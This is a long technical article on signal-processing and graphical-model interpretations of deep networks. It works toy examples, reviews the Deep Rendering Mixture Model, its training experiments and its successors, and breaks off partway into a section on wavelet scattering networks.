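# Signal-processing and graphical-model accounts of how deep networks turn inputs into recommendations

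## From input to recommendation: the layers and the two kinds of account

A deep network is a mathematical function that passes an input, such as an image, a recording or a passage of text, through a sequence of simple computing steps, called layers, to produce an output. In many uses the output is a recommendation, such as a diagnosis, a label for a photograph or the next word of a sentence. Engineers choose how many layers to use and of what kind. A training procedure then sets the numbers inside them by making small, repeated corrections on examples. A doctor could read all of those numbers and still not know why the network recommended a referral for one patient and not for another.

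There are two families of theory about how a deep network's layers turn an input into a recommendation. In graphical-model accounts, the layers infer the hidden causes behind the input. In signal-processing accounts, they filter the input, drop its weak parts and break the rest down into a few known patterns.

Balzano, Bruna Estrach and colleagues (2026), in *Guest Editorial for Part 1 of the Special Issue*, describe signal processing as the extraction of useful information from noisy and incomplete measurements, traditionally with the help of a known model of the signal, such as the harmonics of an instrument or the physics of a scanner. Deep learning has a similar aim, they write, but uses large datasets in place of the known model. An engineer who derives a filter from the physics of a scanner knows what the filter is for, but someone has to work out the purpose of a learned filter after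 training.

### What a layer computes

A layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. An activation function then acts on the sum. The number that comes out is the unit's activation, and the same word covers the list of numbers that a whole layer produces. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, define a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before, by a chain of equations. For two hidden layers the chain is

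h₁ = ϱ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ϱ(W₂h₁ + b₂), output = W₃h₂ + b₃,

where x is the input, each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of biases and ϱ is the activation function. A common choice for ϱ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max{0, z}, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Without some such bend, depth would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

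A network of this type with three inputs, hidden layers of four and six units and one output has 53 weights and biases. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had 60 million, as Stanković and Mandic note in *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified* (2021).

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image or signal. A filter with M weights computes

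y(n) = w(0)x(n) + w(1)x(n+1) + … + w(M−1)x(n+M−1) + b

at each position n. It needs only M + 1 numbers, however long the signal is. Pooling usually follows: it replaces the activations in a neighbourhood by one value, often their maximum. The maximum is the same wherever in the neighbourhood it occurred, so pooling gives the network some tolerance to shifts of the input.

### The example network

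Suppose a network reads four samples of a heart trace and recommends whether to refer the patient to a specialist. It has one filter, (−1, 1), which subtracts each sample from the one after it. It then adds a bias of −1, applies a ReLU and takes the maximum over all positions. Finally, it subtracts 1 from the maximum to give a score, and a positive score means "refer". The table shows how the network processes two inputs, the trace x = (0, 0, 3, 1) and the same bump one sample earlier.

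| Step | Trace (0, 0, 3, 1) | Shifted trace (0, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (−1, 1) | (0, 3, −2) | (3, −2, −1) |
| Add the bias −1 | (−1, 2, −3) | (2, −3, −2) |
| ReLU | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract 1: the score | 1 | 1 |
| Recommendation | refer | refer |

Both traces get the same score. The tolerance fails at the edge of the recording. For (3, 1, 0, 0), the jump up to 3 comes before the first sample, so the differences are all zero or negative, and the score is −1.

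The rule has no medical merit, but anyone can check it. Its four numbers specify that a patient should be referred if any sample exceeds the previous one by more than 2.

Those numbers are hand-picked. Training would have set its own by a procedure that Stanković and Mandic describe in detail. It measures the error, for instance as L = ½(score − target)², and moves each weight w a small step against the slope of the error, from w to w − α ∂L/∂w. Suppose the target for the first trace is 2, so the score is 1 too low, and the step size α is 0.1. Only the position that gave the maximum affects the slopes, and the filter's inputs there were 0 and 3. The slopes for the two filter weights are 0 and −3, so the filter changes from (−1, 1) to (−1, 1.3). With the other numbers fixed, the score rises to 1.9. Nothing in this procedure refers to jumps, frequencies or hidden causes, so whether a trained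 filter detects any of them depends on the data and the training, and has to be established by measurement.

### Attention and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. According to IEEE's overview *Deep Learning*, the design has scaled to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. A transformer splits text into words or pieces of words and keeps a running list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. At the end, the stream is therefore the sum of the numbers that first represented the word and the outputs of all the layers. A final weighted sum turns the stream into a score for every possible next word.

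The layers alternate between feed-forward layers, which work on one position at a time with weighted sums and an activation function as above, and attention layers, which move information between positions. An attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can use. The product of the query and each key gives a matching score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The output is the average of the values under these weights. If two earlier positions have matching scores of 0 and 1.1, their weights are about 0.25 and 0.75. If their values are 4 and 8, the output is 7, and adding it to a stream that held 2 gives 9. Attention is harder to describe as a fixed filter than convolution is, because it computes its weights from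 each text, while a convolutional filter uses the same weights for every input.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

In the example network, the reason for a referral can be read almost directly from the weights. This quickly becomes harder as networks grow, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every circuit, meaning every part of the network that still connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates that matched the activations, and found an average of about 536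 interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and searching for parts of the network that could implement either one. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings per network from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training one network on several logic functions at once, up to four, lowered the number. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem of multiple readings may not carry over to language models, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects it to disappear.

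Two incompatible accounts of what a network's layers do can match its behaviour on every input, and its inner activations, equally well. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic alternative to seeking the one true explanation, which is to ask whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and lets people change it. That standard may be enough for a hospital. Berner and colleagues list medical diagnosis among the applications that require a significant level of control and predictability.

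### Hidden causes and messages

A graphical model is a probability distribution over many variables, drawn as a graph whose links show which variables depend directly on each other. Some variables have known values, such as an instrument reading. Others are latent, which means they are not observed and have to be inferred. The aim is to compute the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence.

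A small example has three yes-or-no variables: a heart condition C, a sharp rise R in the heart's true signal, and an alarm S on the monitor. C links to R and R links to S, with no loop, so the graph is a tree. One patient in ten has the condition. The rise occurs in 90% of patients with the condition and 10% of those without. The alarm sounds in 80% of cases with a rise and 20% of those without. We observe that the alarm sounds, while C and R remain latent.

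Belief propagation finds the posteriors by passing messages along the links. The message from S to R is the pair (0.8, 0.2), the probability of the alarm with and without a rise. The message from R to C sums over both possibilities for R. If the condition is present, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and if it is absent, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, gives 0.074 and 0.234. The posterior probability of the condition is 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.234), or about 0.24. A message from C to R, (0.18, 0.82), gives the posterior for a rise in the same way, about 0.47. A variant called max-sum inference takes maxima instead of sums and adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. It returns the most probable setting of all variables, here no condition and no rise, with a probability of about 0.53.

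*Neural Enhanced Belief Propagation on Factor Graphs* (Garcia Satorras and Welling, 2021) writes the distribution as a product of factors, each of which links a few variables: p(x) = (1/Z) ∏ fₛ(xₛ), where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In belief propagation, a variable's message to a factor is the product of the messages from its other factors. A factor's message to a variable is the factor times the messages from its other variables, summed over all values of those other variables. On a tree, the result is exact if the model is right. On a graph with loops, it is an approximation, and the messages may never converge. Belief propagation still works very well for decoding error-correcting codes used in Wi-Fi and 5G, because their graphs have few links and long loops.

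This resembles a deep network, where numbers also travel along links and each node combines what arrives by a local rule. But course notes from Sailing Lab's *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* point out that every node in a graphical model has a meaning, whereas training sets a network's intermediate values to whatever serves the final measure of success, and what those values mean is typically not the focus. C, R and S have meanings because someone defined them. Anyone giving a graphical account of a trained network has to say which latent variables its activations represent, and show that they do.

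### Filters, frequencies and dictionaries

Signal processing starts instead with the shape of the input. A filter is a fixed pattern of weights that slides along a signal and responds where the signal matches it. Stanković and Mandic point out that a convolutional layer computes a matched filter, the standard tool for finding a known shape in a noisy recording. Strictly, the operation is a cross-correlation, since the layer does not reverse the pattern as a true convolution would. On this reading, the filter (−1, 1) detects an upward step, the bias and the ReLU remove weak matches, and pooling keeps the strongest match but not its position.

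Engineers also describe a filter by its effect on frequencies. Any finite signal is a sum of slow and fast waves, and a filter strengthens some of them and weakens others. The filter (−1, 1) doubles the fastest possible alternation, turning (1, −1, 1, −1) into (−2, 2, −2). It blocks the slowest component, a constant signal, by turning it into zeros, so adding 5 to every sample of a trace cannot change the recommendation.

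A dictionary is a set of patterns, called atoms, that can be combined in weighted sums to build signals. Suppose the atoms are steps that begin at different samples: (1, 1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The trace (0, 0, 3, 1) is then 3 times the third atom minus 2 times the fourth. This description is sparse, meaning that it uses only a few atoms, and the search for such descriptions is called sparse coding. The example network computes the differences (0, 3, −2), which are the weights of the last three atoms. Its bias and ReLU then remove the negative weight and shrink the 3 to a 2, leaving one active atom. Researchers now fit such dictionaries to the activations of language models, learning the atoms from data.

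### Three strengths of claim

Accounts of both families come at different strengths, and papers do not always make clear which one they intend.

Some papers claim only that a network can be written as a graphical model. *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks* (2020) presents a network as a type of graphical model called a chain graph, and the pass from input to output as approximate inference on it. *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Li, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) constructs infinite trees that correspond exactly to networks. Such results can be correct and useful for proofs. But a construction that covers networks in general also covers a network with random weights, so it cannot explain why one diagnostic network is good and another is useless.

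If we interpret the example network's score as the logarithm of the odds that the patient needs a specialist, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score of 1 into a probability of 0.73, and "refer" means a probability above one half. This rewriting is easy because the same formula can be applied to any score from any network. But data could contradict one of its consequences. The score can never fall below −1, so even a perfectly flat trace gets a probability of 0.27. If far fewer than 27% of patients with flat traces need a specialist, this interpretation is false, even though the algebra is correct.

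A design claim is the stronger claim that engineers built the network this way. Garcia Satorras and Welling did so with a decoder for error-correcting codes. Each round of their system performs the updates of belief propagation, and a trained network then corrects the messages. Such a system certainly performs inference, because its designers built it in. The design doesn't settle what the learned corrections mean, since no rule of probability constrains them. Similarly, deriving a convolutional layer from a probability model of how images arise shows which assumptions would justify the layer, but not whether training makes them true.

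The claim that training produced a structure nobody had built in needs the most evidence. For example, a convolutional layer has the formula of a matched filter whatever its weights are. In *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) claim that learning in convolutional networks also performs matched filtering. Only the weights and activations of trained networks can support this second claim.

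### What safety research needs, and four tests

AI safety researchers want accounts of this sort for oversight. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published Richard Mallah's map of research topics, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*. Mallah placed these accounts under monitoring, which covers methods that help people understand what a system is doing, why, and what alternatives it evaluated. He called the understanding and visualisation of learned representations "a large need". He also warned that a system that only seems interpretable can create security problems, because its explanation may be gamed.

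Mallah's ranking of methods is a reason for caution about graphical accounts in particular. He listed Bayesian networks, causal networks and rule lists among the more explicitly interpretable models, and graphical models among the less typically interpretable ones. These categories overlap, since a Bayesian network is a graphical model with directed links, but the distinction fits the cases above. The tree of condition, rise and alarm is easy to follow because it has three named nodes. An infinite tree that reproduces a trained network has unnamed nodes, so turning a network into one does not make it readable.

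Four tests follow from all this, and they apply to any account from either family.

1. Does it hold for trained networks? An identity that is true for all weights does not pass, and neither does a design that training may have altered. Someone has to measure.

2. Does it predict something new? The reading of the example network as a detector of jumps larger than 2 predicts that the trace (0, 2, 4, 6) brings no referral, although it climbs twice as high as the original. The differences are (2, 2, 2), the maximum after bias and ReLU is 1, and the score is 0, so the prediction is right.

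3. Does it support a repair that works? If a cardiologist wanted that steady climb referred, the same reading points to the number to change. Subtracting 0.5 at the end, in place of 1, lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.5 and gives the climb a score of 0.5. It also refers every patient whose largest jump lies between 1.5 and 2, so a repair needs checking on more than the case that prompted it.

4. Does it reach networks in use? An account of a network with four numbers, or of one trained on XOR, may be complete and still say little about a transformer with hundreds of billions of parameters.

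## A convolutional network derived from a model of how images arise

Photographs of a cat differ in the cat's position, its pose and the lighting. Statisticians call these nuisance variables because they don't affect the label "cat". *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2016) presents a graphical model in which a class and a set of nuisance variables together produce an image. It then derives a procedure for inferring the class from the image, and the steps are those of a convolutional network: filtering, ReLU and max pooling. The model is called the Deep Rendering Mixture Model, after the computer graphics term for drawing a picture from a description of a scene.

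### From a template to one layer

The version with a single level has three latent variables: a class c, a nuisance variable g, such as the object's position, and a switch a, which is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Every pair of class and position has a template μ, the pattern of pixels that this class produces there. If the switch is on, the image is the template plus random noise. If it is off, the image is noise alone:

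I = aμ + noise.

The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, and has the same variance σ² at every pixel.

Inference goes from the image back to the latent variables. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed image if the hypothesis is true. With Gaussian noise, its logarithm depends only on the squared distance between the image and the template:

ln p(I | c, g, a) = −‖I − aμ‖²/2σ² + constant.

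Multiplying out the square gives

a(⟨μ, I⟩/σ² − ‖μ‖²/2σ²) − ‖I‖²/2σ² + constant,

where ⟨μ, I⟩ is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of template and image. The term with ‖I‖² is the same for every hypothesis, so it cannot affect which one wins. The bracket is a unit's weighted sum, with weights w = μ/σ² and bias b = −‖μ‖²/2σ². The bias makes up for the fact that a template with large numbers produces large products even when it matches badly.

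The ReLU comes from the switch. Let π be the probability that the switch is on before anyone has seen the image. "On" then scores ⟨w, I⟩ + b + ln π, and "off" scores ln(1 − π). The larger of two numbers u and v is always max{u − v, 0} + v, so the better option scores

ReLU(⟨w, I⟩ + b + ln(π/(1 − π))) + constant.

An output of zero therefore means that "off" explains the image at least as well as "on". The last term inside the ReLU lowers the bias for rare features. (The paper's main text prints this term outside the ReLU. The proof in the appendix has it inside, where the algebra puts it.)

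The position variable gives rise to convolution and pooling. The templates for different positions are shifted copies of one pattern, so comparing the image with all of them is the same as sliding one filter across it, which is convolution. Max pooling then selects the most probable position by taking the maximum of the results. The whole calculation is max-sum inference, which finds the most probable combination of class, position and switch.

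### The example network as a detector of rises

The example network fits this description exactly if the template is (−1, 1), the noise variance is 1 and the switch is equally likely to be on or off. The template's squared length is 2, so the bias is −1, as in the network.

For the trace (0, 0, 3, 1), the pooled value of 2 is then the log-likelihood ratio between a rise at the second position and noise alone. The template for a rise at that position is (0, −1, 1, 0). The squared distance from the trace is 6 for this template and 10 for a flat line, and half the difference is 2. The trace is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as probable with the rise as without it. The network subtracts 1 at the end, so it recommends a referral when the likelihood ratio for the best position exceeds e, about 2.7.

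A doctor who wants to know whether there is a rise anywhere does not care about its position. The correct calculation for that question sums over positions instead of taking the maximum. The three likelihood ratios are e⁻¹, e² and e⁻³. They add up to about 7.81, and the logarithm of that is about 2.055, very close to 2. (Both figures leave out the same constant for the prior probability of each position.)

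The agreement doesn't hold for every trace. For the steady climb (0, 2, 4, 6), all three positions have a log-likelihood ratio of 1, so the maximum is 1, but the sum gives 1 + ln 3, or about 2.10. Summing therefore ranks the climb slightly above the sudden jump, while the network ranks it far below. The network's score measures how good the best single explanation is, which can differ a good deal from how probable a rise is.

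### The noise-free limit and normalised images

Patel and colleagues justify taking the maximum by letting the noise go to zero, where one hypothesis dominates the others. In the example, reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 makes every log-likelihood ratio four times as large. The sum over positions is then about 8.00 for the jump and 5.10 for the climb, so summing and maximising rank the two traces in the same order.

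Real images contain noise, and the peer reviewers raised this problem. NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its five reviews of a draft that had experiments only on handwritten digits. One reviewer wrote that any practical conclusion was suspect if the paper's assumptions, above all the absence of noise, failed in practice. Another, the only one to claim expert knowledge, objected that keeping only the best explanation discards the uncertainty about the latent variables. That uncertainty is a large part of what a probabilistic account could offer a hospital, since a doctor would want to know when two explanations are almost equally good.

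The paper also assumes normalised images, whose squared length is 1. The algebra for one layer doesn't need this, because the term with ‖I‖² drops out. In the example network, normalising would change the trace to roughly (0, 0, 0.95, 0.32). The filter's largest output would then be 0.95, which the bias and ReLU would reduce to zero. No normalised trace could lead to a referral, because the filter's output could not exceed 1.41 and a referral needs more than 2. So the templates and the noise have to be scaled to suit the normalisation. A reviewer added that most networks normalise after the convolution, whereas the derived network normalises before it.

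### Many levels

A single position cannot capture how a real object varies, and a separate template for every combination of nuisances would be hopeless. Ten independent choices among four positions already give 4¹⁰, or about a million, templates per class. Patel and colleagues build the template in levels instead. At the top is a coarse template for the class. At each level below, every point of the coarser picture draws a small pattern at one of four neighbouring positions, or draws nothing if its switch is off. The patterns add up to a finer picture, and noise at the bottom completes the image. In symbols, the full template is

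μ(c, g) = Λ₁Λ₂ … Λ_L μ(c),

where each Λ is a table of numbers that depends on the positions and switches of its level. The model stores patterns for each level and not for each combination, which reduces the number of parameters exponentially.

Inferring the class means finding the largest product of μ(c, g) and the image over all positions and switches at all levels. The rule max{ab, ac} = a·max{b, c}, which holds when a is not negative, makes this manageable. It allows the calculation to settle the lowest level first and pass only the maxima upwards:

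I(ℓ+1) = max Λᵀ I(ℓ) = MaxPool(ReLU(Conv(I(ℓ)))).

Here I(0) is the image, I(ℓ) is the output of layer ℓ, Λᵀ is the table of level ℓ+1 with rows and columns exchanged, and the maximum is taken over the positions and switches of that level. The layer outputs are the messages of max-sum inference. The predicted class is the one whose coarse template gives the largest product with I(L), the output of the last layer.

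Without the condition on a, max pooling can pass on the wrong activation. Suppose two positions give activations of 2 and 5, and the template above them has the value −1 at that point. Their contributions are −2 and −5, so the position with the 2 is the better choice, but max pooling passes on the 5. Patel and colleagues therefore require all intermediate templates to be non-negative, although the lowest pattern, such as (−1, 1), may still contain negative numbers. Without this requirement, their proof leads to a different network, in which signs from the higher levels determine whether a unit keeps its positive or its negative values. An ordinary classifier does not send such signs down, and a single negative weight in its last layer violates the requirement.

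In the appendix, the proof for many levels also assumes that the bias terms are zero and that every complete template has the same squared length. These assumptions are hard to reconcile with the derivation of a single layer. In the example network, the squared length is 2 with the switch on and 0 with it off. The bias of −1 comes from that difference and would disappear if the lengths were equal.

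The derived network also differs from the well-known networks of its time. A reviewer pointed out that VGG, an image classifier, applies several convolutions before it pools, and that GoogLeNet combines parallel branches. The paper's claim to reproduce convolutional networks exactly therefore holds only for one arrangement of layers.

### The discriminative relaxation

In the rendering model, a filter and its bias both come from the same template, so neither is free. Eliminating the template gives the constraint

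b = −σ²‖w‖²/2 + ln(π/(1 − π)),

where b now includes the term for the switch. Ordinary training sets w and b separately. Patel and colleagues bridge the gap with a procedure called discriminative relaxation. It starts from generative training, which looks for the parameters θ that make the observed images and labels most probable together. The quantity to maximise has two parts:

ln p(c, I | θ) = ln p(c | I, θ) + ln p(I | θ).

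The first part concerns the label given the image, and the second concerns the image itself. The procedure gives the second part its own copy of the parameters and lets the two copies differ. The second part then no longer affects the classifier, so it can be ignored. The last step removes the formula that tied the weights and biases to the templates, which leaves ordinary classifier training. Patel and colleagues present the extra freedom as an advantage, because the network can compensate when real data violate the model's assumptions.

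Because of this freedom, a single training step on the example network can move the bias away from the value the model's probabilities require. The step described earlier, with a target of 2 for the first trace, changes the filter from (−1, 1) to (−1, 1.3). If the bias trains too, the same step raises it from −1 to −0.9. With a noise variance of 1 and even odds for the switch, the constraint requires the bias to fall to −(1 + 1.69)/2, or about −1.35.

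The constraint can be tested only if the filters of a layer share one noise level and one prior. Otherwise, a different prior could justify any bias of any single filter. The new bias, for example, is correct if a rise has a probability of 0.61 before anyone sees the trace. With a shared noise level and prior, the biases should fall linearly as the squared lengths of the filters grow, which anyone with the weights of a trained network could plot. Patel and colleagues did not report such a check, so the derivation alone does not pass the first test, which requires evidence from trained networks.

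The final output can still estimate the probability of a label given the image, and doctors can compare that estimate with patients' outcomes. A ReLU may still detect whether a feature is present, and a pooling step may still search over positions, but these are now hypotheses about each trained unit. An activation of 2, for example, no longer has to mean that the data are 7.4 times as probable with the feature as without it.

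The relaxation also discards the probability of the image itself. Suppose a loose electrode produces the trace (0, 0, 10, 0). Its squared distance is 82 from the best template and 100 from a flat line, whereas noise of variance 1 would produce about 4 on average. Neither hypothesis fits the trace well, and the full generative model could reveal this. But the network's score is 8, which looks like a very confident referral.

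### Experiments on digits and photographs

Patel and colleagues also based another training method on the generative model. It repeatedly infers the latent variables of each image and reconstructs the image from them, then adjusts the parameters by gradient descent. Their main benchmark was MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

With one layer, a variant of the model with Gaussian variables at the top misclassified 1.21% of the test images, against 1.30% for an ordinary convolutional network of the same layout. With five layers, the ordinary network did better, misclassifying 0.81% against 0.89%. These gaps are nine and eight images out of 10,000, and the paper doesn't report how much the error rates vary across repeated runs. The results support only the claim that the two methods are about equally accurate.

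The one-layer model needed 18 passes through the training data to reach an error of 1.5%, while the ordinary network needed 40. Counting passes favours the new method, because each of its passes also reconstructs every image. The expert reviewer complained that the draft compared numbers of iterations and ignored how much computation each one took.

The gains were larger when labels were scarce. In semi-supervised learning, a system trains on many images but only a few have labels, and a model of how images arise can also learn from the unlabelled ones. With 100 labels, the best five-layer version had an error of 0.57%, against 22.98% for an ordinary convolutional network. The best competing method in the paper reached 0.93%, but it had no information about which pixels are neighbours.

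*Semi-Supervised Learning with the Deep Rendering Mixture Model* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) showed where this result came from. It added two penalties to the training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages predicted class probabilities that stray far from the classes' prior probabilities. The non-negativity penalty discourages negative numbers in the intermediate templates, and so enforces the condition that the derivation needs. The table gives percentage error rates on MNIST.

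| Penalties used | 50 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.73 | 13.41 | 2.35 |
| Non-negativity | 22.10 | 12.28 | 2.26 |
| KL | 2.46 | 1.36 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from the KL penalty, which is not specific to the rendering model. Variational autoencoders, another type of generative model, use a similar term. The non-negativity penalty, however, follows from the theory. On its own it helps little and makes the result with 50 labels slightly worse, but adding it to the KL penalty more than halves the remaining error at 50 and 100 labels. This is decent evidence that the theory can guide design.

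Photographs were harder to classify. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, the nine-layer rendering model of Patel and colleagues had an error of 23.24% with 4,000 labels, while three competing methods had errors between 18.6% and 20.4%. With all 50,000 labels, its error was 11.37%, against 9.27% for an ordinary network of similar layout. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues reported that adding the non-negativity penalty reduced the error with 4,000 labels to 21.50%.

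### Nuisance variables inside trained networks

Patel and colleagues also predicted from their theory that an ordinary network trained only on class labels should come to represent nuisance variables as well. To test this, they trained a convolutional network to classify computer-generated pictures of objects such as cars and cats, with varying location, pose and lighting. They measured how much a linear formula could recover about the class and the nuisances from each layer's activations. The network held considerable information about both, and it needed more layers to separate them when there was more nuisance variation. The researchers call this strong evidence that depth is necessary.

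This experiment is the closest the paper comes to passing the first two tests, but it supports a weaker claim than the one the paper derives. A layer can contain information that plays no part in the recommendation. A network with random weights also preserves some information about where an object is, so the measurement needs an untrained network as a baseline. Recovering the pose from a whole layer with a linear formula also doesn't test the rendering model's more specific claim that pooling finds the most probable position and a ReLU detects presence.

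Nguyen, Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise and added an ordinary network for comparison. They trained it and a rendering model on 60,000 generated greyscale images whose slant, tilt, depth and position they knew. Both separated the nuisance variables to some degree, but the rendering model kept the information through most of its layers and dropped it only near the classification decision. Their explanation is that the rendering model needs the pose and position to reconstruct the image, while an ordinary network only has to get the label right. If so, the relaxation changes what the layers represent, and findings about a trained rendering model do not automatically carry over to an ordinary network with the same architecture.

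Further evidence comes from images constructed to maximise the score of one class, which often show several copies of the object in different poses. The rendering model accounts for this because each patch can have its own best nuisance value. But the pictures Patel and colleagues cite predate their paper, and they report their own experiments with three well-known networks only as "data not shown". Local pooling might also produce the same pictures without any probabilistic interpretation.

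### Transparent and slender objects

An account that explains a network's failures could help engineers fix them. Patel and colleagues offer explanations for two weaknesses of convolutional networks identified in an analysis of the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

Networks did poorly on transparent objects, such as a glass in front of a patterned wall. The rendering model's prior on the switches favours few causes for each patch, but a pixel that shows the wall through the glass has at least two causes, the glass and the wall. Networks also did poorly on slender objects, which Patel and colleagues attribute to small templates that cannot capture relations between distant parts of an image.

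The explanation for slender objects relies only on the filters being small, so it needs no probability model. The one for transparent objects is more specific to the model, though the paper offers it only as a possibility. It suggests changing the prior so that several causes can share a patch, then deriving the corresponding network and checking whether it recognises glasses better without losing accuracy elsewhere. The paper reports no such experiment, so the third test remains open.

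### A successor with a different source for the bias

The missing biases led to a new model, presented in *A Bayesian Perspective of Convolutional Neural Networks through a Deconvolutional Generative Model* (2019). Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, who included all three creators of the earlier model, criticised it for treating the latent variables of different levels as independent. In a picture of a person, for example, the position of the head restricts the position of the eyes.

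The deconvolutional generative model places a joint prior on the positions and switches at all levels. The prior probability of a combination increases with a sum over all levels. Each point whose switch is on adds to this sum its bias times the value the model renders there.

Inference in this model again gives a convolutional network, now with biases. If some intermediate images contain negative numbers, the network computes only a lower bound on the true maximum. By changing the model, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues also derived batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and the skip connections of ResNet, which carry a layer's input past the layer.

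The bias of −1 in the example network corrects for the length of the template in the one-level model of Patel and colleagues, but represents a prior expectation about the feature in the new model. The network is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from its weights which interpretation is right. The match with convolutional networks also does not show that images arise as the new model describes, because Nguyen, Ho and colleagues chose the prior so that inference would take the form of such a network.

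The model did lead to a new training method. The method adds a second branch that has the same weights, takes minima where the first branch takes maxima, and is trained to lower the probability of wrong labels. On CIFAR10, this reduced the error of a strong network by 0.26 percentage points, to 2.30%. On ImageNet, the share of images whose correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 7.21% to 7.04%. These gains are small, and they don't establish whether the trained layers infer positions and switches.

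### Feedback from the generative model

*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) builds the generative model into the running network. Its system, CNN-F, first makes an ordinary pass from image to label. A return path then generates the features expected given the predicted label and the latent variables. The system moves its current features part of the way towards the generated ones and makes another forward pass. The aim is a state in which the label, the latent variables and the features are each the most probable given the other two.

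The return path provides the signs that an ordinary network lacks. Where the generated feature is negative, pooling takes the minimum, so it correctly passes on the 2 in the earlier example with activations 2 and 5. The proof still assumes that the generated features have constant length and that all labels are equally likely.

Huang and colleagues tested a small version of CNN-F on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, using adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to cause errors. Although CNN-F had trained only on clean images, it resisted the attacks better than an ordinary network, and more rounds of feedback increased its resistance. Attacks on the full sequence of rounds were weaker than attacks on the first pass, partly because some of the operations have no usable gradient for an attacker to follow. The reported accuracy is for the stronger attack, but a better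 attack on the full sequence might still lower it.

These papers date from 2016 to 2020, so they cannot show whether anyone uses the approach in 2025 or 2026. Their derivations cover convolutional networks and start from fixed templates, so they do not extend without changes to attention layers, which compute new weights for each input.

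## Wavelet filters, and why a small shift can change the answer

The rendering models of the last section explain the form of a convolutional network, but its filters still come from training. To find out what training contributes, researchers can replace the trained filters with ones designed in advance and measure how much accuracy the network loses. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat (2012) built an image classifier with no trained filters. It uses wavelets, which are short waves that fade to zero on both sides.

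### The scattering transform

A wavelet's values add up to zero, so it doesn't respond to a constant signal. The example network's filter, (−1, 1), is about the simplest case. Bruna and Mallat made a family of wavelets by stretching a larger wave to several sizes and rotating it to six directions.

They wanted a description of the image that doesn't depend on where things are. The obvious method is to average each filter's responses over the image, but with a wavelet the average is always zero. For a bump (3, 1) with zeros on both sides, the filter (−1, 1) gives 3, −2 and −1, which cancel. Bruna and Mallat therefore take the modulus, or absolute value, before averaging. The responses become 3, 2 and 1, and their sum is 6 wherever the bump is. The first-order coefficients are

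S₁(λ₁) = |x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ φ,

where x is the image, ⋆ means convolution, ψ_λ₁ is the wavelet with size and direction λ₁, and φ is a smooth window that averages over about 2^J pixels.

Averaging loses information. The bump (2, 3) gives responses of 2, 1 and −3, so its moduli also add up to 6. To recover some of what the averaging removed, the transform applies wavelets to the moduli and repeats the procedure:

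S₂(λ₁, λ₂) = ||x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂| ⋆ φ.

If we use (−1, 1) again for the second pass, the moduli 3, 2, 1 give 3, −1, −1, −1, and the moduli 2, 1, 3 give 2, −1, 2, −3. The absolute values now add up to 6 for one bump and 8 for the other, so the second-order coefficients distinguish them. (The full transform uses wider wavelets in the second pass, because the moduli vary more slowly than the original responses.)

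The procedure can be repeated, but orders beyond the second recover little more of the signal. On a standard set of photographs, with the largest averaging window, the first-order coefficients held 73% of the signal's energy (the sum of its squares), the second-order 22% and the third-order less than 4%. Bruna and Mallat stopped at the second order.

Scattering networks use complex-valued wavelets, so each response has an amplitude and a phase. The amplitude measures how strongly the pattern is present, and the phase records where the crests of the wave fall. The network then takes the modulus, which keeps only the amplitude. In principle the amplitudes of many overlapping wavelets determine the phases, but the averaging that follows makes exact recovery impossible. Losing the phase matters more for tasks that need a result for every pixel. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder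 for Dense Predictions* (2026) describes a scattering network that keeps the phase, and its maps for landscapes, animals and sharp-edged shapes show phase energy concentrated at edges and boundaries.

### What the stability theorem covers

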